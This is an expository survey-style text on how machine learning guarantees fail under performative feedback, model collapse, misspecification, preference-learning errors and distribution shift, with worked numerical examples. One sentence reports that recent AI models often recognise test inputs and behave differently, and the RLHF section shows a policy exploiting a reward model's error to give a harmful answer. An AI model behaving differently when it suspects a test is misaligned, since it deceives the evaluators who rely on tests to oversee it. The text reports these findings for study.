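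A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. At the bank's stable point, the average squared error is 0.16. If the bank predicted a 0% default rate and set its interest rates accordingly, 10% of borrowers would default. The prediction would be 10 percentage points too low, but the average squared error would fall to 0.10, because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer people default.

An exaggerated forecast can also have lower error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin that becomes more biased as the forecast moves further from 50%. In one version, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. If the forecast is 83%, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average error is slightly lower because the coin has become more predictable. If the forecast were a borrower's chance of default, the model with the lowest error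 would do more harm than the stable one.

Online learning, in which a model keeps learning as it makes predictions, has guarantees that need no fixed distribution. Seldin explains that they typically limit regret, the model's extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, and that some hold even against an adversary. But regret is usually calculated on the data that actually occurred. At the bank's stable point, 20% of borrowers default, so a fixed prediction of 20% looks best in hindsight and the regret is about zero. The calculation leaves out the borrowers who would have repaid if the bank had predicted 0%.

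The convergence theorem requires a minimum curvature that neural networks generally lack. Perdomo and colleagues show that without it, retraining can fail to converge even when the data respond only weakly to the model. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, but people may take months to learn how a system treats them. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory assumes the data respond smoothly to the model, whereas related work starts from the goals of the people affected.

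### Police patrols and crime records

In the bank example, the prediction changes the outcome. A prediction can also change what gets recorded without changing the outcome. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies programs that use crime records to decide where to send police. In its simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the recorded crimes, and the police record only crimes that the officer sees.

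Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of seeing a crime on a visit to the first area and an 11% chance in the second. Ensign and colleagues proved that the second area eventually gets all the patrols, even though sending the officer there slightly more often would match the difference. This happens because more patrols there lead to more records, which lead to more patrols. If the two rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, so the program never learns that the rates are equal.

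The loop can be very slow. By a rough calculation from the model, the records would have to grow billions of times over for the second area to go from an even split to 90% of the patrols. The loop works much faster when the rates differ more or the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using data from Oakland, California, with each record having a 1% chance of disappearing every day. An area that should have received 56.7% of the patrols ended up with all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

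Crimes reported by residents reduce the error, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. But they remove it only if the program ignores the crimes that officers find.

The proposed repair is to discard some of the records. If the officer spends 90 of 100 days in the first area and 10 in the second, we would expect 9 recorded crimes in the first and 1.1 in the second. The program then keeps each crime with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols:

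9 × 10% = 0.9 and 1.1 × 90% = 0.99.

The ratio is now the correct 10 to 11. This filter is a form of importance weighting, and it works because the probability of collecting each record is known. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the inputs of PredPol, a program used in Los Angeles and other American cities. In simulations, its patrols then fluctuated around the correct shares.

The repair assumes that, in every area, officers find crimes at the true rate and residents are equally likely to report them. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are uneven. If officers overlook more crime in one area than in another, correcting for the number of visits does not remove that error.

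### Models trained on the output of earlier models

Language models learn from the web, which contains more and more text written by language models. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Rare cases are the most likely to disappear. Suppose a program generates artificial scans, and one in 1,000 shows a rare tumour. If the next program learns from 1,000 of these scans, there is a 37% chance that none shows the tumour. In that case, the program cannot learn to generate the tumour, and neither can any later program that learns only from its output.

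In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a small language model got worse when they trained each generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, it answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. The decline was small when they kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. In a linear model, if each generation learns only from the latest output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times the first model's error. If new output is added to all the earlier data, including the original real data, the error never exceeds

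1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = 1.64

times that of the first model. The terms shrink because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

In 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even when most training data are real, a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the finding of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay bounded without falling to zero. Researchers use "collapse" both for error that grows without bound and for error that stops falling, and in 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term.

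Current practice differs from the experiments that produced the worst collapse, because developers keep their older collections of human text and often select or check generated text before training on it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, the answer key adds information the model did not have. Language models have also continued to improve as generated text has spread across the web. A general collapse therefore seems unlikely as long as developers keep real data and check what they add. The loss of rare dialects or unusual subjects is harder to rule out, because it barely changes average scores.

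Recycled labels can do harm with far less publicity. Suppose the hospital's classifier is wrong on 5% of scans, and radiologists who see its answer accept nine out of ten of its mistakes, which then go into the records as correct diagnoses. If the hospital tests the classifier on 10,000 of these records, the measured error is 0.5%, and even after adding the margin of 1.36 points, the true error appears to be below 2%. A new classifier trained on the same records would learn the old one's mistakes and pass the same test. To avoid this, the hospital needs radiologists to diagnose some scans without seeing the classifier's answer.

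Recent AI models often identify inputs as a likely test and may then behave differently. Even a test with correct labels and realistic inputs is therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

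## Models that cannot represent the truth

A model can fail even if its data are independent, correctly labelled and drawn from a distribution that never changes. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The linear rules that misclassified half of Long and Servedio's four points were misspecified because none of them could give the right probabilities. Misspecification causes similar errors in ordinary statistical estimates and in programs that try to learn what people want.

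In the earlier blood test example, 98% of patients have readings around 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other 2% have an inherited condition that raises their readings to about 200. A statistician who doesn't know about the condition models all the readings with a single bell curve. She fits it by maximum likelihood, the usual method, choosing the mean and standard deviation that make the recorded readings most probable. With enough patients, the mean is 102 and the standard deviation is 17.2.

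The fitted curve describes neither group. It implies that 44% of readings lie between 90 and 110, but the real share is 67%. It also implies that 0.26% of readings are above 150, but the real share is 2%. Data from another million patients would only make the estimates of the mean (102) and standard deviation (17.2) more precise.

### The closest available model

The fitted curve is still the best in its class by one measure, the KL divergence. This measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for the true distribution P:

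KL(P, Q) = average of ln P(y) − average of ln Q(y).

Both averages are over data drawn from P. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Only the second average depends on Q, so the Q with the highest average of ln Q(y) has the lowest divergence. Maximum likelihood picks the Q with the highest sample average, and the sample average approaches the true average as the sample grows. Its choice therefore approaches the member of the class closest to P in KL divergence.

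Robert Berk proved a corresponding result for Bayesian inference in 1966, and Halbert White analysed maximum likelihood under misspecification in 1982. At best, a likelihood method can be expected to reach the member of the model class closest to the truth, and it may fail to do so if the theorems' technical conditions don't hold.

The logarithm heavily penalises a model that assigns a very low probability to something that happens, so 2% of the patients can raise the fitted standard deviation from 10 to 17.2. But the closest member can still be correct for some purposes. The fitted mean of 102 is the true average over all patients, which may be all the statistician wanted to know.

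Misspecification also affects the stated uncertainty. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives each setting of the parameters a weight before any data arrive. It multiplies each weight by the likelihood, the probability that the setting gives to the data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the total weight. If the model is correct and the data are plentiful, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

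Suppose the statistician assumes a standard deviation of 10, which is right for most patients, and estimates only the mean. With 10,000 patients and a prior that favours no particular value, the 95% credible interval extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate. But the actual standard deviation of the readings is 17.2, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample than the model predicts, and the interval contains the true mean only about 75% of the time. With a million patients, the interval's width and the estimate's variation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the interval still contains the true mean only about 75% of the time.

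*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result, which Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved in 2012. The posterior settles around the member of the model closest to the truth, but its width reflects how much the data would vary if the model were true. More data usually reduces the effect of a badly chosen prior, but not that of a badly chosen model.

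One repair is to widen the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. In the blood test example, a power of 0.34 would restore the 95% coverage. Jewson notes that a single power generally cannot restore coverage for several parameters at once. Another repair is to replace the logarithm with a measure that gives extreme readings less influence. The estimated mean would then be close to 100, which describes most patients better but is no longer the average over all patients.

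### Easy data that mislead Bayesian inference

In the blood test example, the posterior concentrates around the best available model. But *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simple problem in which the posterior moves away from the best available model as the amount of data grows.

A coin toss decides how each data point arises. On heads, X is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and Y is pure noise with an average of zero. On tails, both X and Y are exactly zero. The task is to predict Y from X with a curve

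Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂X² + … + noise,

which may have up to 50 powers of X. The right answer is the flat line Y = 0. It is in the class, it is the closest member in KL divergence, and the prior gives it substantial weight. The model's only false assumption is that the noise is equally strong at every X.

After 100 data points, the Bayesian prediction is a wiggly curve instead of a flat line. As more points arrive, the posterior shifts to more and more complex curves that predict Y badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same method only on the points from heads, where the noise assumption is true, it did very well. The points at (0, 0) therefore cause the failure, even though they all lie exactly on the correct line.

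A rough calculation shows how such easy points can do harm. Let the noise on heads have a variance of 1. Of the 100 points, about 50 are noisy, and their squared distances from the flat line add up to about 50. Ten superfluous powers of X allow a curve to follow the noise and reduce this sum to about 40. If the model also adjusts its noise level to fit, the likelihood rises by a factor of

(50/40)^(n/2),

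where n is the number of points. With the 50 noisy points alone, the factor is 1.25^25, or about 260. Adding the 50 easy points makes it 1.25^50, or about 70,000. Yet the easy points provide no evidence for the extra powers, because X, X² and all the others are zero at X = 0. Every curve through the origin fits these points perfectly.

Bayesian inference normally penalizes unnecessary terms because it averages the likelihood over all the values each coefficient could take, and most of those values fit badly. With the priors used here, the easy points square the apparent gain from adding such terms but leave this penalty unchanged.

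The posterior also spreads its weight over many curves that agree near the origin and disagree elsewhere, so the combined forecast is narrow at X = 0 and wider at other values. The real data have the same pattern, which no single curve in the class can reproduce. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, although it predicts Y less well. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". Someone who cares only about the probability of the data has no reason to change the method.

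### Learning more slowly

The proposed repair, SafeBayes, again raises the likelihood to a power:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

The power η is called the learning rate. In the rough calculation, η = 0.5 would exactly undo the effect of the easy points, reducing the factor of 70,000 to 260. In the example with 100 points, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4, and its predictions were close to the flat line.

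To find the rate, SafeBayes tries several values and goes through the data in order with each. At every step, it calculates how well a curve drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next point on average. It keeps the rate with the best total score. Bayesian methods normally score the combined forecast of all the curves, but here that would favour a rate close to 1, because hypercompression improves the combined forecast. Scoring the curves one at a time shows how much their predictions differ.

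SafeBayes takes more computation than standard Bayesian inference because it updates the posterior after every data point for each learning rate it tries. A low rate also slows learning. At a rate of 0.4, 100 data points count as much as 40 normally would, and at zero the posterior stays equal to the prior. In the experiments with a correct model, SafeBayes was hardly worse than standard Bayesian inference and sometimes better. One of its four versions did poorly.

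Grünwald and van Ommen showed the failure in simulations but did not prove it. It also appeared when the inputs were independent random variables instead of powers of X. When Bayesian inference used a single large model instead of choosing among many, it eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem. How often real data cause the same problem is an open question. Noise that is stronger in some places than in others is very common, but datasets in which half of the points lie exactly on the right line are rare.

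### Inferring what people want

Models of people are almost always misspecified. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what someone does and infers their goals as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. To do this, the program needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how goals lead to actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common ones. In the first, people always choose the best action. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. In the third, they maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

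All three treat people as rational apart from some randomness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people also deviate from rationality in systematic ways. For instance, experiments suggest that people discount the future at a higher rate over short delays than over long ones, but most of the methods assume a constant rate.

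A program can also be wrong about the options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A program that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

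How close must a behavioural model be to the truth? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a formal definition. Let f be the model that the program assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Each turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

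- If f with reward R₁ produces the same policy as g with reward R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- If f produces the same policy with R₁ and R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- The person never follows a policy that is impossible under f.
- f and g are different.

The first condition is the more important one. It limits the program's error, because R₁ is the reward the program infers and R₂ is the person's true reward. The second condition ensures that the program would also do well if its model were correct. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For most unrelated pairs, it is close to 0.5.

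The standard models are very fragile by this definition. If the program is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, or about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, no ε below 0.5 can be guaranteed in any environment where actions make a difference.

A small example shows how this happens. A person at A can go straight to C or take a detour through B. Going straight is worth 1 and the detour is worth nothing. The person values a reward one step later at 90% of an immediate one and, being Boltzmann-rational, goes straight 73% of the time. The program assumes a rate of 91%. It could infer the true reward, but it could just as well infer a reward of 910 for reaching B and a penalty of 1,000 for going on to C. At the assumed rate, the detour is still worth

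910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0,

so both reward functions predict the observed behaviour exactly. At the person's real rate, the second one makes the detour worth

910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10.

A robot that pursued this reward at the correct rate would take the detour, which the person does not want. More observations of the same person in the same place could not rule out this reward.

Some mistakes do no harm. If the program is wrong only about how random a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are, it still ranks all policies correctly.

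### How much do small errors matter?

These theorems concern the worst case. A program biased toward simple explanations would be unlikely to infer a reward of 910 followed by a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the program to plausible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. But the true reward function must then be among those considered plausible, and that assumption can also fail.

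Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They do prove that if actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In the proof, however, the person has an odd preference for the exact actions in the data, as if a driver favoured an angle of 3.217 degrees but not 3.216. Hong and colleagues consider such a preference unlikely in practice.

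Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c everywhere. Roughly speaking, an action that loses appeal as a parameter rises cannot regain it as the parameter rises further. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × KL,

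where KL is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the bound is 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better models of people would pay off steadily. In simulated grid worlds and a spacecraft landing game, including tests based on real people's play, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

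Skalse and Abate object that the bound measures numerical error in the reward function, which can be small even when the learned reward leads to the wrong actions. For example, a reward function that gives 0.01 for turning left is numerically close to one that gives 0.01 for turning right, but they lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which the detour example violates. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which the concavity assumption fails. The two sets of theorems are compatible, since one describes what can go wrong and the other gives conditions under which the numerical error stays small.

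Simulations suggest that the harm from a wrong model depends heavily on how the model is wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and a program that inferred their goals from their behaviour. When the program used the standard model, which treats people's errors as random, its estimate of their goals could end up worse than before it observed them. For example, when a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away, the program infers that the person likes the small one almost as much. When the program assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often still did much better than with the standard model.

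A person's bias can even help a program infer their preferences, if the program models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned far ahead behaved in much the same way whichever set they had, but the behaviour of short-sighted drivers narrowed the possibilities to about two.

Freedman and colleagues likewise found that wrong assumptions about a person's options vary in their effects. The harm and benefit cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from the real options as from the assumed ones, and if either set is equally likely to be the real one. The worst results came when the assumed options included the person's best option but the real ones did not. In one simulation, people considered only routes that ended at a goal, so they walked through lava to reach it. The program assumed that they had also considered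 and rejected a safe route that ended elsewhere, so it inferred badly mistaken preferences.

Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not solve the problem. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate a person's goals from their biases. Someone who always takes the best action for their goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always takes the worst action for achieving it.

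### Preference training that lowers the reward

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare answers instead of watching what they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns to score answers from these comparisons. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual assumption about people is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

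1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose it 73% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two stages. It treats the language model itself as a reward model, with an implicit reward for each answer of

β · ln(new probability / original probability),

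where β is the strength of the penalty. DPO adjusts the language model until these implicit rewards predict people's choices as well as possible. This is equivalent to RLHF if the language model can represent every possible distribution over answers. Real models cannot, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when a model cannot represent the true rewards, DPO finds the implicit rewards closest to them in KL divergence. Each pair of answers is weighted by how often the data compare it, so the trained model can depend on which comparisons the developers collected.

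Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. The implicit rewards, apart from a constant that does not affect comparisons, are βθ, −βθ and 0. The third response's implicit reward is therefore halfway between the other two for every value of θ, although its true reward is the lowest.

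Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting βθ to 1. With β = 2, θ is 0.5. Raising the first response above the third automatically pushes the second, which is the best, below both. The first response now has a probability of 51% and the second only 19%, so the average reward is

0.51 × 2 + 0.19 × 3 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.88,

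with the probabilities rounded. Training has made the model worse than it was at the start. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and an algorithm that finds the best possible θ, so neither bad data nor imperfect training is responsible.

The outcome depends on the mix of comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ in the right direction. If the other two pairs are equally common, it moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third responses make up more than about 65% of the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model is not affected, because it evaluates the responses that the language model actually gives. These are the results for β = 2:

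| Method | θ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between first and third | 0.50 | 19% | 1.88 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.21 | 41% | 2.08 |
| AuxDPO, any mix that includes all pairs | −0.25 | 42% | 2.09 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | −0.33 | 45% | 2.13 |

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response, to account for the part of the true reward that the language model cannot express. Without a restriction, these numbers could fit all of people's choices and the language model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that would not change the result of RLHF, at least for small changes to the model.

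So in the example, the adjustments for the first two responses must be equal. Setting both to 2.5, the third to 1 and βθ to −0.5 reproduces the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 exactly. This fits every pair perfectly, so it no longer matters which pairs are most common. As β grows, the model stays closer to its starting point and the result approaches that of RLHF.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After AuxDPO training on general preference data, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When the training data came from part of the test itself, the model scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. The study also measured how often the models rated the better of two answers higher. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 of these comparisons,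 though another variant, IPO, beat AuxDPO in one. These gains are large, but they do not prove that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores, because AuxDPO's extra numbers, two for each comparison in the training data, may help in other ways too.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong. If people choose at random one time in ten, a true difference in reward of 5 looks like 2.8, while a difference of 1 looks like 0.9. The larger difference shrinks much more, so the program underestimates how much better the best answers are. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) develops methods that learn the relation between rewards and choices from the data instead of assuming it. The methods' main guarantees still require that the language model can represent the best policy, an assumption that fails in the example with three responses.

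### Accurate rewards and bad behaviour

RLHF did well in that example because its reward model was perfect. A reward model with a small average error can still lead to very bad behaviour, because the error is averaged over the answers in its data, and RLHF then changes which answers the language model gives.

Suppose a language model can answer a question in 1,000 equally likely ways. Of these, 999 have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The last one is harmful and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The average error is 0.001. If the language model maximises only this score, it will give the harmful answer every time.

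The penalty for moving away from the original behaviour helps only if it is strong enough. Under RLHF, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 0.1% to 13%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 96%.

In 2024 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For a given distribution of data, a sufficiently low average error guarantees good behaviour. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic distributions where a reward model has an error that low and training on it can still produce a very bad policy. They found similar problems when training included a penalty of the kind used in RLHF.

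The example shows why both results hold. An answer with a probability of 0.001 contributes a thousandth of its error to the average. If the average error were at most 0.0001, the reward model could be wrong about the harmful answer by at most 0.1, and the answer would still score well below the others. If the harmful answer were a hundred times rarer, the average error would have to be a hundred times smaller to give the same protection. Most answers that a real language model could write are far rarer than that.

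## Guarantees that test or relax their own assumptions

An ordinary learning algorithm returns a rule whether or not its data meet the conditions of its guarantee. Some newer algorithms check part of those conditions first and return no rule if the check fails. Other methods need weaker conditions but guarantee less. For example, a method might guarantee only a short list of diagnoses that probably includes the right one.

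### Checking the training data

Finding the linear rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is intractable in general. It is much easier if the inputs are Gaussian, meaning here that each measurement independently follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A hospital that uses such an algorithm needs a reason to believe its data are Gaussian, but no finite sample is enough to test for every possible departure. Even with 100 yes-or-no features, checking that all combinations are equally common takes on the order of 2^50 examples, or a million billion.

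Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, showed that a much weaker test can be enough. They pair the learning algorithm with a tester that must accept the data with high probability if the assumption is true. For any data, there must also be only a small probability that the tester accepts and the learned rule breaks the agnostic guarantee, which requires its error to be within ε of that of the best rule in the class. The tester may therefore accept data that are not Gaussian, as long as the differences do not mislead this algorithm.

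For linear rules, the tester computes moments (averages of the measurements, their powers and their products) and compares them with the values for Gaussian data. With 100 measurements, there are 5,150 moments up to order two and about 4.6 million up to order four. An ordinary test set cannot replace this check, because it can show that the learned rule is wrong on 30% of scans but not whether another linear rule would be wrong on only 10%.

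Checking the assumption adds fairly little to the running time for linear rules, but for some classes it takes far longer than the learning. One such class is the rules that label a convex region (one without dents or holes) positive. With n Gaussian measurements per example, a known algorithm learns these rules in time that grows roughly exponentially with √n. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any algorithm that also checks the assumption needs time exponential in n.

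### Checking for a shift

These testers assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, dropped that condition. In their framework, TDS learning, the algorithm receives labelled scans from an old hospital and unlabelled scans from a new one. It either refuses, or accepts and returns a rule. If some rule in the class is right at both hospitals, the algorithm must meet two requirements:

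- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its rule is wrong on at most a share ε of the new hospital's scans.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An algorithm that always refused would be sound but useless, so the definition also requires completeness. But completeness applies only when there is no shift at all, so the algorithm may still refuse when the shift is harmless.

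The most general algorithm works by matching moments:

1. Compute the moments of the new inputs up to some order.
2. Refuse if any of them differs noticeably from the corresponding moment of the old inputs.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to the old labels, coded as +1 for "tumour" and −1 for "clear", and answer with the polynomial's sign.

Even a small group of unusual patients clearly changes the moments. Suppose that blood readings at the old hospital follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, after rescaling. At the new hospital, 2% of patients have the inherited condition from the earlier example, which puts their readings around 10 on this scale. The average reading rises only from 0 to 0.2, but the average square rises from 1 to 3 and the average fourth power from 3 to about 215, so the algorithm would reject the new hospital's data.

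To see why matching moments protect accuracy, take two linear formulas in a single reading x. Their difference is also linear, a + bx, and the average of its square is

a² + 2ab · (average of x) + b² · (average of x²).

If the averages of x and x² are the same at both hospitals, any two linear formulas in x have the same average squared difference at both. The same holds for polynomials of degree k if the moments (the averages of powers of x) match up to order 2k.

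The true rule jumps from "clear" to "tumour", so it is not a polynomial. The proof therefore uses two polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on the old data. Because the moments match, the gap is also small on the new data. The rule lies between the two polynomials for every possible input, so the fitted polynomial stays close to the rule at the new hospital too.

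For linear rules on d Gaussian measurements, this takes about d^(1/ε²) time, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. The exponent is around 100 at ε = 10% and around 10,000 at ε = 1%, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. If some linear rule is exactly right at both hospitals, Klivans and colleagues reduce the exponent to the order of log(1/ε). When the old scans determine the boundary very precisely, their algorithm only has to count how many new scans fall in the narrow band where the plausible boundaries disagree.

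For other classes, TDS learning is provably slow. Under a monotone rule on yes-or-no features, an additional symptom can change the answer from "healthy" to "ill" but never back. Any TDS algorithm for monotone rules with d features, or for convex regions, needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from one of the two hospitals once d is large enough. At 1,000 features, that formula gives about a trillion. Ordinary learning of the same classes takes time that grows roughly exponentially with √d.

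### When the diagnoses change too

If no rule is perfect at both hospitals, the guarantee must include λ, the combined error of the best single rule at the two hospitals. Suppose the new hospital's scans have the same distribution as the old one's, but every correct diagnosis is reversed. Because the scans match, completeness requires the algorithm to accept, and a rule that was right about nearly every old scan is wrong about nearly every new one. The theorem still holds because λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues use this example to prove that every TDS algorithm must have an error that grows in proportion to λ.

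Their general theorem allows an error of up to 32λ + ε, which exceeds 100% once λ reaches 3.2%. Later definitions allow λ, plus the error of the best rule on the old data, plus ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the middle term. He requires that, for every rule f in the class, the learned rule h satisfies

(share of new scans on which h and f disagree) ≤ (error of f on old scans) + ε.

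As in the earlier adaptation bound, the error of h on new scans is at most the error of f on those scans plus the rate at which h and f disagree on them. If f is the rule with the lowest combined error, this total is at most λ + ε. If that rule errs on 5% of scans at each hospital, the bound is 10% + ε, compared with 15% + ε under the earlier definition. An algorithm can try to meet this requirement directly because it involves no labels from the new hospital, but λ remains unknown without those labels.

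*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to neural networks that predict a number instead of a yes or no. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. It assumes nothing about the new inputs, but it needs a limit on how large the correct answers can be, since a few enormous ones could dominate the squared error. For deeper, more general networks, the running time grows exponentially with the number of units in the first layer, so the algorithm is too slow to provide a guarantee for the networks that companies deploy.

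### Refusing single cases

Refusing all of the new hospital's patients because 2% are unusual is wasteful. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning, which refuses individual cases instead. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier trained on lung scans from before COVID-19 should still diagnose familiar scans but decline those that show the new disease.

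The algorithm returns a classifier and a selector, which decides which scans to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of old scans that the selector rejects plus the share of new scans that it accepts and the classifier gets wrong is at most ε. The guarantee requires that some rule in the class is right everywhere and that the correct answer for each input has not changed.

The limit on how many new scans the selector may reject depends on how much the distribution has shifted. If the new hospital treats only patients with an unknown disease, the selector should reject every scan. In general, the share of new scans it rejects is at most the share of old scans it rejects plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of inputs. For the hospital whose mix changed from 90% fixed and 10% portable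 scans to 40% fixed, 40% portable and 20% from a third scanner, the distance is 0.5, so a selector that rejects 1% of old scans may reject up to 51% of new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way, then searches for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on nearly all the old scans but disagrees on many of the new ones. It rejects every scan on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. In the earlier example where healthy old patients had readings below 100 and new ones above 200, cut-offs at 150 and 400 disagree about every new patient, so Rejectron rejects them all.

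Rejectron has to examine a batch of new scans before accepting or rejecting any of them. If it checked scans one at a time, an attacker who found a single scan that the classifier gets wrong could submit it thousands of times, and Rejectron would not detect the repetition.

The method also needs more training data. With n examples and a class of VC dimension v, ordinary learning has an error of about v/n if the class contains a perfect rule, while PQ learning has a larger error of about √(v/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learning method can avoid this larger error. With v = 11 and 110,000 scans, the errors are 0.01% for ordinary learning and 1% for PQ learning, ignoring constants and logarithms.

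If no rule is perfect, reducing mistakes means refusing more scans. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest current bound. Suppose the best joint rule errs on 1% of scans at each hospital, and no rule does better on the old ones. If the selector may reject 10% of old scans, at most 21% plus ε of new scans are both accepted and misclassified. If it may reject 20%, the limit falls to 11% plus ε.

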